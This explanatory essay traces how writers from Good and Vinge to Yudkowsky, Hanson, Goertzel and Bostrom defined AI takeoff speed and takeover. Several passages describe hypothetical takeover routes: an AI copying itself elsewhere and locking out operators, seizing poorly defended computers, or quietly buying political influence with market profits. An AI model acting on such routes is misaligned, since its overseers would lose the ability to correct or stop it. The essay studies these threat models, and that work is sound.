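# Meanings of fast and slow takeoff and of takeover in AI risk discussions

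## What takeoff and takeover refer to

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) risk, *takeoff* means the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI far beyond it. *Takeover* means that humans lose control to AI systems, or that a few people use those systems to gain control over everyone else. How fast takeoff happens is a separate question from who holds power afterwards.

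Early writers often discussed takeoff and takeover together. They imagined a "hard takeoff", in which a single machine improves itself within hours or weeks, so that takeoff and takeover are more or less the same event. Later writers have described takeoffs that last for years, and takeovers in which no machine suddenly becomes powerful. They have also redefined both words more than once, so two people can picture the same future and disagree about whether its takeoff was fast.

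### From human level to superintelligence

Most authors start a takeoff at artificial general intelligence (AGI) and end it at superintelligence, but they disagree on where either point lies. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sets the bar higher, at systems that are "generally smarter than humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It also lists many rival definitions, including one that grades AI on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

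AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. On their scale, a machine that only equalled human experts at everything would fall between AGI and superintelligence. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on which end point is chosen, even if the same machines arrive on the same dates.

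Some of the progress from one point to the other could come from more computing power, better algorithms or large groups of AI systems working together. The most discussed route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which is then even better at developing AI. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that this loop might produce.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

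Good's argument establishes the direction of AI progress more than its speed. Suppose AI ability doubles every year. That is exponential growth, which is fast but steady. Now suppose each doubling halves the time the next one takes, so that the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. The intervals add up to two years, so in theory ability becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this pattern hyperbolic growth and its endpoint a singularity. Nothing physical grows like that for long. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape, since training runs, experiments and chip production all take time, energy and money even if AI does all the thinking. But they say nobody knows when those frictions will start to slow AI research.

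Part of the loop already exists. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents produce over three days' worth of research for each day the company's human researchers work. That figure measures the volume of research, which does not by itself determine how much sooner a better model arrives.

Recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff are distinct concepts. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, points out that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a sudden leap without any self-improvement, and that self-improvement might begin gradually. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts what he calls a slow takeoff.

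### Timelines and takeoff speed

A *timeline* is an estimate of how long it will take to reach some milestone, such as AGI. Takeoff speed concerns what happens around or after that milestone. Ben Pace makes this distinction in his entry on timelines for the forum LessWrong.

One forecaster might expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2038, while another expects AGI in 2045 and superintelligence ten days later. The first forecast has the shorter timeline and the slower takeoff. It also has superintelligence arriving about seven years earlier, so a slower takeoff does not necessarily mean that superintelligence is further off. Under the first forecast, people have a decade to live with human-level AI, study it, and change course, compared with ten days under the second.

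This distinction matters more now than it did when hardly anyone expected AGI soon. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that many people who are unworried about AI catastrophe now share the short timelines of worried people. Cotra suspects that the remaining disagreement is about takeoff. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year.

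On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then develops, in months or less, technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the loop of AI improving AI also needs robots and factories, so the change is more gradual and people outside the AI companies see it coming, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. According to Cotra, many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or perhaps only to keep its present pace. All three views have the same 2028 milestone.

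In practice the two estimates are linked. Cotra notes that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later date for fully automated science. The definition of AGI also links them, though less obviously. People with the very shortest timelines tend to mean a weaker kind of AGI, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. Suppose two people agree on every event of the next decade, including superintelligence in 2035. If one calls a 2027 system AGI and the other reserves the term for a 2033 system, they will report takeoffs of eight years and two years, and may well argue about the difference.

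In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test. The test results do not settle whether Astra is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. If Huang and Brockman are right, takeoff has begun under any definition that counts it from the arrival of AGI.

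*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar earlier dispute, over a 2023 claim that a language model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. People largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence, so more data about the model would not have helped them much.

### Ability and power

Takeoff is a change in what AI can do, while takeover is a change in who makes the most important decisions. A system capable of seizing control might never do so, because it has no goal that this would serve. The usual worry is about *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. Humans could also lose control to systems that never sought it, by handing over so much of the economy and the state that they can no longer take it back. Writers on AI risk call this *gradual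 disempowerment*. Some count it as a takeover, while others reserve the word for a deliberate seizure of power.

Good's paper already contained both the question of machines' ability, in its claim about an intelligence explosion, and the question of power. It called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) but did not believe the condition would hold. He thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail because of its speed. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers gets a year of thought in about half a minute of their time, and over some years of its own time it would surely find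 a way out.

Vinge's argument about confinement is reasonable, but it assumes that the confined mind wants to escape. A mind without that aim does not pose this problem, however fast it thinks.

A system's intelligence also differs from what it can accomplish in the world. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that no one can be certain it could cure ageing or build swarms of nanobots. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument against fast-takeoff scenarios that depend on new physical inventions. Inventors have to test hypotheses, and greater intelligence cannot always shorten physical tests. The paper acknowledges that software is an exception, since its tests can run very quickly. This exception is large, because an AI system that sought power through computer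 networks, money and persuasion would not need to invent much hardware first. The need for physical tests would therefore slow only some routes to takeover.

The table below crosses the speed of progress with the outcome for human control. The examples are imaginary.

| | Humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick progress** | A laboratory's AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a month. When its operators tell it to stop, it stops. | A laboratory's AI makes the same leap in a month. It has goals of its own, copies itself to computers elsewhere and locks its operators out. |
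| **Gradual progress** | AI improves over twenty years. Governments test each new generation and withdraw the systems that fail. | AI improves over twenty years. Companies, armies and ministries hand over one decision after another, until nobody can run them without AI or overrule it. |

"Humans keep control" doesn't specify which humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond* warns that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, just as a misaligned system could. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and a government or a company could hold one as well as a machine. A person might therefore reclassify the obedient laboratory AI in the first cell as a case of takeover if its operators used it to rule everyone else.

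The table also does not imply that the four outcomes are equally likely. OpenAI has said that a slower takeoff is "easier to make safe", and many people who work on AI risk would agree. That is a causal claim that needs evidence, and defining a fast takeoff to include loss of control assumes it is true.

### Why the definitions matter

People who use these words differently can argue at length without disagreeing about anything. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is forecasting the first system with a given ability and the economist is forecasting its effects on society. Sarma and colleagues add that some disagreement remains even when everyone shares the same definitions and data. Still, wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey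 of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Wording can also affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 wargames, participants recommended dramatically different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

Forecasts and policy papers use the same terms, often with new start and end points. In his takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, Tom Davidson asks how long it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This takeoff ends at roughly the point where Bostrom's begins. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of international agreements to restrain AI, takeoff runs from an AI that automates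 machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. That is probably too short an estimate of the time to superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' sense. The catastrophe in the model is "a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI", so the paper depends on the meanings of both "takeoff" and "takeover".

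Companies use the same terms when they discuss limits on their own work. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it nears "systems capable of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI's agents already do much of its research, but whether the company is close to such systems depends on how much of the self-improvement loop must run without people before the phrase applies.

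## Hard takeoff as the sudden rise of a single AI

### Vinge's hundred hours

By September 1998 Vernor Vinge had described three possible futures, in which the singularity never happens, comes with a hard takeoff, or comes with a soft one. He set these out in *Singularity* (1998), a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. He used "singularity" in a non-mathematical sense, to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which progress takes forms that people find harder to understand than any past advance.

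The message gave no durations, but Vinge (2005) did in a conference talk. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff is over in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and has no obvious precursors.

Neither definition requires a single machine. In the 1998 message, Vinge thought AI had a high possibility of a hard takeoff, but he also listed biological advances, the growth of the internet, and "intelligence amplification", meaning technology that makes humans smarter. His first bet was a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", in which superhuman intelligence arises from huge numbers of small connected devices rather than from a single AI. His second was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software.

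Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing", mainly because nobody could prepare for it. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race. He was more hopeful about a soft takeoff. He wanted more work on intelligence amplification so that researchers could keep up, though he admitted that this might not slow events down.

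He had little evidence for the figure of 100 hours. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that most of his friends thought so quick a transition terribly unlikely, and he defended it with two analogies. Early humans learned to hunt new prey far faster than other predators could evolve to, so something smarter than humans might gain a similar speed-up. And the Slammer worm, malicious software, had reached nearly every computer it could infect within about 20 minutes. But Slammer only copied itself, so its speed doesn't show how quickly a program can become more intelligent. The hunting analogy supports a large speed-up but no specific figure.

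### From fast self-improvement to near-absolute power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute for AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, did think of hard takeoff as the work of one machine. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how to build an AI that would stay benevolent however capable it became. He wanted designers to plan for the most difficult case. An accountant who is being careful about a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a careful engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky drew up a table on the same principle, with the cautious assumption of a forecaster next to the cautious assumption of an AI designer. These are four of its rows, in slightly plainer words:

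| | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for an AI designer |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-improvement** | Slow, and needs human help or real-world operations | Rapid and self-directed |
| **Speed of takeoff** | Slow takeoff: months or years to an AI beyond human level | Hard takeoff: weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| **Balance of power** | The AI works within the world economy and must cooperate with humans to survive | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and is drastically more powerful than anyone else |
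| **Pulling the plug** | Someone can always switch off the first version | The first version must contain no error that people cannot recover from |

Because these are separate rows, a reader can, for example, pair a hard takeoff with a working off switch. Yudkowsky also listed the number of AIs as its own assumption, and he treated a single AI as the less cautious option. A careful designer should prepare for many different AIs, any one of which could do severe damage.

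A few pages later, however, he joined the rows together. He was now describing the future he thought most likely, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone builds a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself.
2. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. It doesn't have to wait for human engineers, so it soon becomes superintelligent.
3. It then develops the most advanced technology that physics allows, by the quickest available route. This includes nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule.
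4. With nanotechnology it can make whatever it needs. It no longer depends on humans, and they have nothing comparable with which to resist it.
5. It therefore has, at least in potential, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

Yudkowsky called this power unavoidable, "a direct consequence of the maximum potential speed of self-improvement". But speed gives the leader this power only if it is also far ahead of everyone else, which depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff. Suppose the nearest rival is a month behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have been superintelligent for more than three weeks before the rival starts. If takeoff lasts four years, the rival reaches every level one month after the leader, and neither can easily dominate the other. A rival that copies or steals the leader's methods may close the gap in either case.

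The argument also depends on nanotechnology arriving quickly. If it took ten years of experiments, the superintelligence would rely on human laboratories, electricity and goodwill during that time. It might still gain power by persuasion or fraud, but that is a different route, and people would have more chances to block it. A short takeoff makes the conclusion more plausible, since it leaves less time for rivals to catch up or for anyone to shut the AI down, but it doesn't guarantee it. The separate rows of the table are therefore a better guide than the paragraph that merges them.

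Yudkowsky did not think that such power had to be bad. He thought people who assumed so were confusing having absolute physical power with ruling as a dictator. The speed of takeoff would determine who had power, but he thought the fate of everyone else would depend on the AI's goals. An AI with no evolved urge to abuse power might leave people alone, or might intervene only to stop them harming one another. In what he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence runs all the matter in human space much as an operating system runs a computer, and makes it impossible to kill or injure people without their permission. This is a takeover in the broad sense, because humans would no longer have final control, but Yudkowsky offered it as a possible result of success.

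### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI's sudden leap far beyond everything around it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. The question combines how fast AI gains power, whether a single AI does so, and how much power it gains, and one could answer each part differently.

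Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) contains his main case for speed, which begins with an analogy to bonds. An investor who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, so total earnings are y = mt, where m is the yearly return and t is time. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. Human inventors are more like the investor who spends, because their technology improves while their brains stay the same. An AI that rewrites its own methods reinvests its gains in its ability to invent. Yudkowsky thought this process would either peter out or accelerate explosively, which he called going "foom". A gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

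Yudkowsky also described ways growth might jump. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times better at improving itself, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. He also noted that processors run at billions of steps a second, while neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so the right software might suddenly turn existing hardware into something very fast.

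These are reasons to expect uneven growth, but they don't establish that the whole takeoff would last only weeks or hours. A reader pointed out under the post that m in the bond equation can have any value. Something that grows exponentially can double every hour or every decade, and nothing in the mathematics separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky answered his critics in the comments that human timescales are a narrow slice of all the possible ones, so an AI's progress will most likely be either too slow to matter to us or too fast to follow. Another commenter, Phil, replied that humans will do the early work on any AI and will build its parts for some time afterwards, which ties it to a human timescale at the start. I think Phil is right about that early stage, which is also when people would have the most control.

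Yudkowsky's reason for expecting only one such AI was that ability doesn't add up across separate minds. Four chimpanzees together are not as capable as one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read all their papers and can connect them directly. Extra computing power would therefore achieve more in the leading AI than if it were divided among many lesser ones. An AI that seized the internet's spare computers could also defend them against its competitors.

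Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help make better tools, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan, and Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be more believable. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

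Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting. An obvious weakness is that Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not replace them or make them cleverer. Engelbart's case is better evidence about how useful inventions spread than about what happens when an AI improves itself.

Hanson's more detailed scenario concerned emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. He expected dozens of groups to try making them once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. He did not expect the leader to get much more than a year ahead, because the others would learn from its success and its secrets would leak. The leader would also want to sell its emulations early, because the revenue would be irresistible. A leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson expected self-interest to discourage the rich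 and powerful from wanton destruction, as it always had.

Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate, thought this underestimated what a leader could do with copies. A government could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them at high speed, some doing research and others operating military robots. He suggested that it might extend its control over the rest of the planet within days. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay loyal, because twins often fight and ideologues often split into factions. In Shulman's scenario, the emulations obey the government that made them, so humans could take over the world without an AI rebelling.

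Hanson did expect rapid change. He counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. If the pattern held, the next jump would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in between a week and a month. Doubling every month would make an economy about 4,000 times larger in a year, whereas an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

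It is therefore misleading to place Hanson on the slow side of the debate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair", like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That fits how he thought inventions would build on one another, but not how quickly he thought output might grow. His growth figures also create a difficulty for his case against a single winner. If one project kept monthly doubling to itself for a year, the length of lead he allowed, it would be thousands of times larger before anyone followed. His case therefore depends on trade and leaks spreading the growth, and a leader that could do without trade and keep its secrets would undermine it.

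The growth figures are uncertain. Four events are a small sample, and Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky objected that all recorded economic history depends on human brains running at the same speed, so it may be a poor guide to an economy in which the brains change too.

"Takeover" had more than one meaning in these exchanges. UberTool takes over by underselling its competitors. In Yudkowsky's post "The First World Takeover", what takes over is the first molecule that copied itself. Before it, one star's long life did nothing to make the next star burn longer. The molecule's copies contained errors, some of which made the copies better at replicating, and so natural selection began. Yudkowsky called this a takeover because everything alive descends from that molecule, so the future came to depend on it far more than on any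 other molecule nearby. This takeover started in a single place, but the molecule had no goals and defeated no one, and its descendants took billions of years to produce humans.

### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the argument in terms that economists could test. He focused on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to become a better thinker.

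He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes, by which time the level had risen about 16,000-fold. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the reactor had reached the same k without relying on delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken less than 1.5 seconds.

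Yudkowsky described three possible results for AI:

- **k below 1.** Each further improvement costs much more than the last. AI progress fizzles, and machines may never be worth using for most skilled work.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and thought it would give humans some chance to react.
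- **k well above 1, without delays.** An AI improves its software and buys or steals more hardware, and has no need to wait for new chip factories. By the time these quick gains run out, it is clever enough to design nanotechnology. This is hard takeoff.

The comparison with the reactor is most useful for showing how delay affects takeoff speed. Two AIs could get equally good returns on their thinking and still take off at very different speeds if one had to wait for chips and the other did not. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the reactor cannot show which case applies to AI. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the reaction would start, but nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence.

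Yudkowsky also treated the number of winners as a separate question, and compared countries with species to explore it. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because human genes did not spread to them. So an AI project's lead might vanish or widen depending on whether its discoveries spread to other projects.

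In Yudkowsky's extreme *local* takeoff, there are few projects, they keep their results secret, and their systems are too different to exchange improvements. A late burst of progress makes a seven-day lead permanent, and the leader can shut down its competitors. In the extreme *global* takeoff, many similar AIs trade improvements, and none gets far ahead. He still expected something closer to the local version, mainly because he expected very large returns. If a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence in five seconds, anyone else would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. But Hanson's arguments, and the faster progress of chess programs once people shared their code, had persuaded him that the global version was "not completely unthinkable".

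A global takeoff would not necessarily leave humans in charge. AIs could trade new thinking methods among themselves but could not easily install them in human brains, so humans might fall behind the whole population of AIs at once and lose control without any single AI gaining it. A local takeoff could go well if the winning AI had the right goals, and Yudkowsky repeated that a hard takeoff was not necessarily bad. His 2013 account therefore separates how fast AI improves from how many AIs share in the improvement, which his 2001 default scenario had combined. In both accounts, whether humans fare well is a further question.

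### Goertzel's semihard takeoff

Some later definitions make the loss of human control part of a hard takeoff. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* describes a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in ability over "minutes, days, or months", in which the AI gains power "without human control". The critique *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines foom as an intelligence explosion in days or hours, after which the AI disempowers or destroys humanity. This makes it true by definition that a hard takeoff leads to takeover. The durations have also changed. A six-month takeoff counts as hard under the wiki's definition but as "slow" in Yudkowsky's 2001 table.

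In *Semihard Takeoff*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2014) accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but expected a "semihard" takeoff, in which an AI takes perhaps five years to get from human level to far beyond it. He thought it very unlikely that an AI would go from subhuman to superhuman in five minutes, partly because its operators would probably notice it ordering hardware or using the network in strange ways. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) likewise expected the gap to be much shorter than the 16 years that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had forecast. Five years is a soft takeoff by Vinge's definition and a moderate one on Bostrom's scale, but Goertzel remarked that it would still be a foom by the standards of human history.

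In Goertzel's scenario, the AI gains power without a sudden leap. It makes a fortune on the financial markets and uses the money to buy influence over the leaders of a small country, Azerbaijan in his example. The country gets richer, sells software, and builds up its defences like any other state. It attacks no one, so foreign governments have little reason to risk a war with it while the AI keeps improving itself. Goertzel thought an early AI might not even need to plan this, since companies and governments would push to use it as widely as they could.

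This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on people noticing the danger in time. In Goertzel's story, people have years to notice, but those closest to the AI are making money from it and don't want to switch it off. Goertzel was fairly relaxed about an AI gaining power in this way, and trusted a well-designed one more than national governments. He worried more about the years when AI is roughly as capable as a human and still needs human help, because it would then have reason to make deals with people, some of whom would want to harm others.

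## Bostrom's timescales and his account of takeover

### Takeoff by the clock

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. The classification does not depend on the number of AIs or on how they improve, both of which were part of Yudkowsky's picture of a hard takeoff.

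Bostrom's labels don't match the older ones. A two-year takeoff is slow in the table from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, soft in Vinge's talk and moderate in Bostrom's book. Bostrom's boundaries also vary slightly within the book. His first list of timescales omits weeks, but in the next chapter he counts a takeoff of weeks as fast and one of "many years" as slow.

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country. It ends at *strong superintelligence*, a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. He fixed both levels as of 2014 so that they would not rise as people became more capable. The end point is higher than his general definition of superintelligence requires, so an AI could meet that definition years before its takeoff ended.

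Bostrom cared about duration because it limits how people can respond. In a slow takeoff, they could try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff, they could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, they would depend on earlier preparations. At most they might manage a simple, planned action, which Bostrom compared to opening the briefcase that controls a country's nuclear weapons.

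Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". Speed alone does not cause loss of control, so he gave further arguments for that outcome in later chapters.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom admitted that a fast takeoff would have no precedent. The agricultural revolution took centuries or millennia, and the industrial revolution took decades or centuries. He still thought a slow takeoff improbable, for reasons that he organised around a formula:

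*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

*Optimization power* is the design effort spent on making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. It includes the system's own work, the work of the project that runs it, and any useful work by the rest of the world. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance doubles, the same effort produces half as much progress. Neither quantity has a unit, and Bostrom called the formula "merely qualitative".

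Bostrom's *crossover* is the point at which the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, both in its own project and in the outside world. He counted the quality of contributions as well as their volume. OpenAI's agents reportedly do more research than the company's human researchers, so they might already be past the crossover if only the volume of work inside the company counted.

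A made-up example shows why the crossover matters. Suppose an AI has 1 point of ability, its developers supply 10 units of effort a month, and every 10 units of effort add a point. If the AI contributes nothing, it gains one point a month and takes 83 years to reach 1,000 points. Now suppose the AI also works on improving itself, supplying one unit of effort a month for each point of ability. At first it gains only 1.1 points a month. After six months it has 10 points and supplies as much effort as its developers, which is the crossover. At 100 points it gains 11 points a month, and it reaches 1,000 points in less than four years from the start.

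Recalcitrance stays constant in this example, and the AI's ability eventually doubles about every seven months. If the AI also became easier to improve as it grew more capable, each doubling would take less time than the last. In Bostrom's example of this, outside effort doubles an AI's ability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and by the same equation the three after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months after the crossover and in theory becomes infinite at 18 months. This is the hyperbolic pattern described earlier, and Bostrom too expected physical limits to interrupt it.

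In Bostrom's equation, each improvement also takes effect immediately. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on how long each cycle of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. He finds that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every new version of an AI needs a month of training and testing, progress may still be extremely fast, but it won't approach infinity at a fixed date as Bostrom's curve does.

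### Grace's doubts about easy improvements

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low just when AI reached human level, because several cheap improvements could be waiting:

- Programmers might be missing a single insight. When they found it, their AI could jump from below human level to far above it.
- An AI might understand text only as well as a ten-year-old but read enormously faster. It could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks and know more than any human.
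- An AI that ran on a personal computer could have thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars.

Bostrom called unused computing power of this kind a *hardware overhang*, and unread text a *content overhang*.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, found the argument unconvincing because developers would use up the easy improvements long before AI reached human level. An AI that could read so fast would probably have read most of the internet while it was still fairly stupid, as part of learning to read. And if more hardware helped and was cheap, its developers would have bought it already. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) adds that how quickly an AI absorbs text is different from how quickly anyone can work out how to build a better AI.

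Participants in the reading group suggested two replies. First, the ability to use a resource might appear suddenly, since a library is worthless to an AI that can't understand text at all. But the overhang can't explain why that ability would appear suddenly. Second, a human-level AI could earn or steal money to buy hardware that its developers couldn't afford. This might matter a lot to nine people in a basement, but much less to a government project that already has plenty of computers.

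Grace's objection has held up well for content. Developers now train language models on a large part of the internet's text from the start, so human-level AI will already have been trained on it. It is less clear whether the objection holds for hardware, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. Even a well-funded project might therefore gain a large AI workforce soon after training the first human-level system.

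Bostrom also had an argument that did not depend on improvements being easy. Even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose slightly, he expected optimization power to increase. A promising AI would attract money and researchers, and after the crossover it would do most of the work of improving itself. Grace thought this was the most controversial part of the argument, because more effort may not bring the crossover close. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spent 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, the improvement would save them only 0.05 percent of their working time, so it would hardly speed up the next improvement. Grace also looked at renewable energy, where government research funding rose steeply around 1980, and saw surprisingly little effect on the rate of technical progress.

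Renewable energy is only one case, and Grace had not investigated it further. The Google example has the same weakness as Hanson's comparison with Engelbart, since a search engine helps engineers but doesn't replace them. Still, Grace was right that Bostrom gave no estimate of how far beyond human level the crossover lies. If the crossover is far beyond that level, AI might improve gradually for years before it improves quickly.

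### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors to judge whether one project could leave all the others behind. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The gap was about 49 months for the atomic bomb, one month for human spaceflight, and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that the leader in such a race is typically a few months to a few years ahead. That lead would be overwhelming in a takeoff lasting days but would matter much less in one lasting decades.

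In takeoffs of moderate length, the leader's advantage over a rival depends heavily on when the rapid growth happens. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The rival started in month 6, so it reaches the crossover only in month 15, and the leader has three months to disable it. A lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. If AI ability doubles every year, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but if ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable.

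This assumes that the rival can't catch up by copying. Bostrom accepted that ideas spread, but he compared a project that falls too far behind to a cyclist who has dropped out of the leader's slipstream, because the project's technology might be too primitive to use the leader's discoveries. An AI that ran its own project would also have no unhappy employees for a competitor to bribe. A government that noticed a moderate takeoff under way could still intervene by shutting down the leading project or by nationalising it, which would preserve the lead but change who controlled it.

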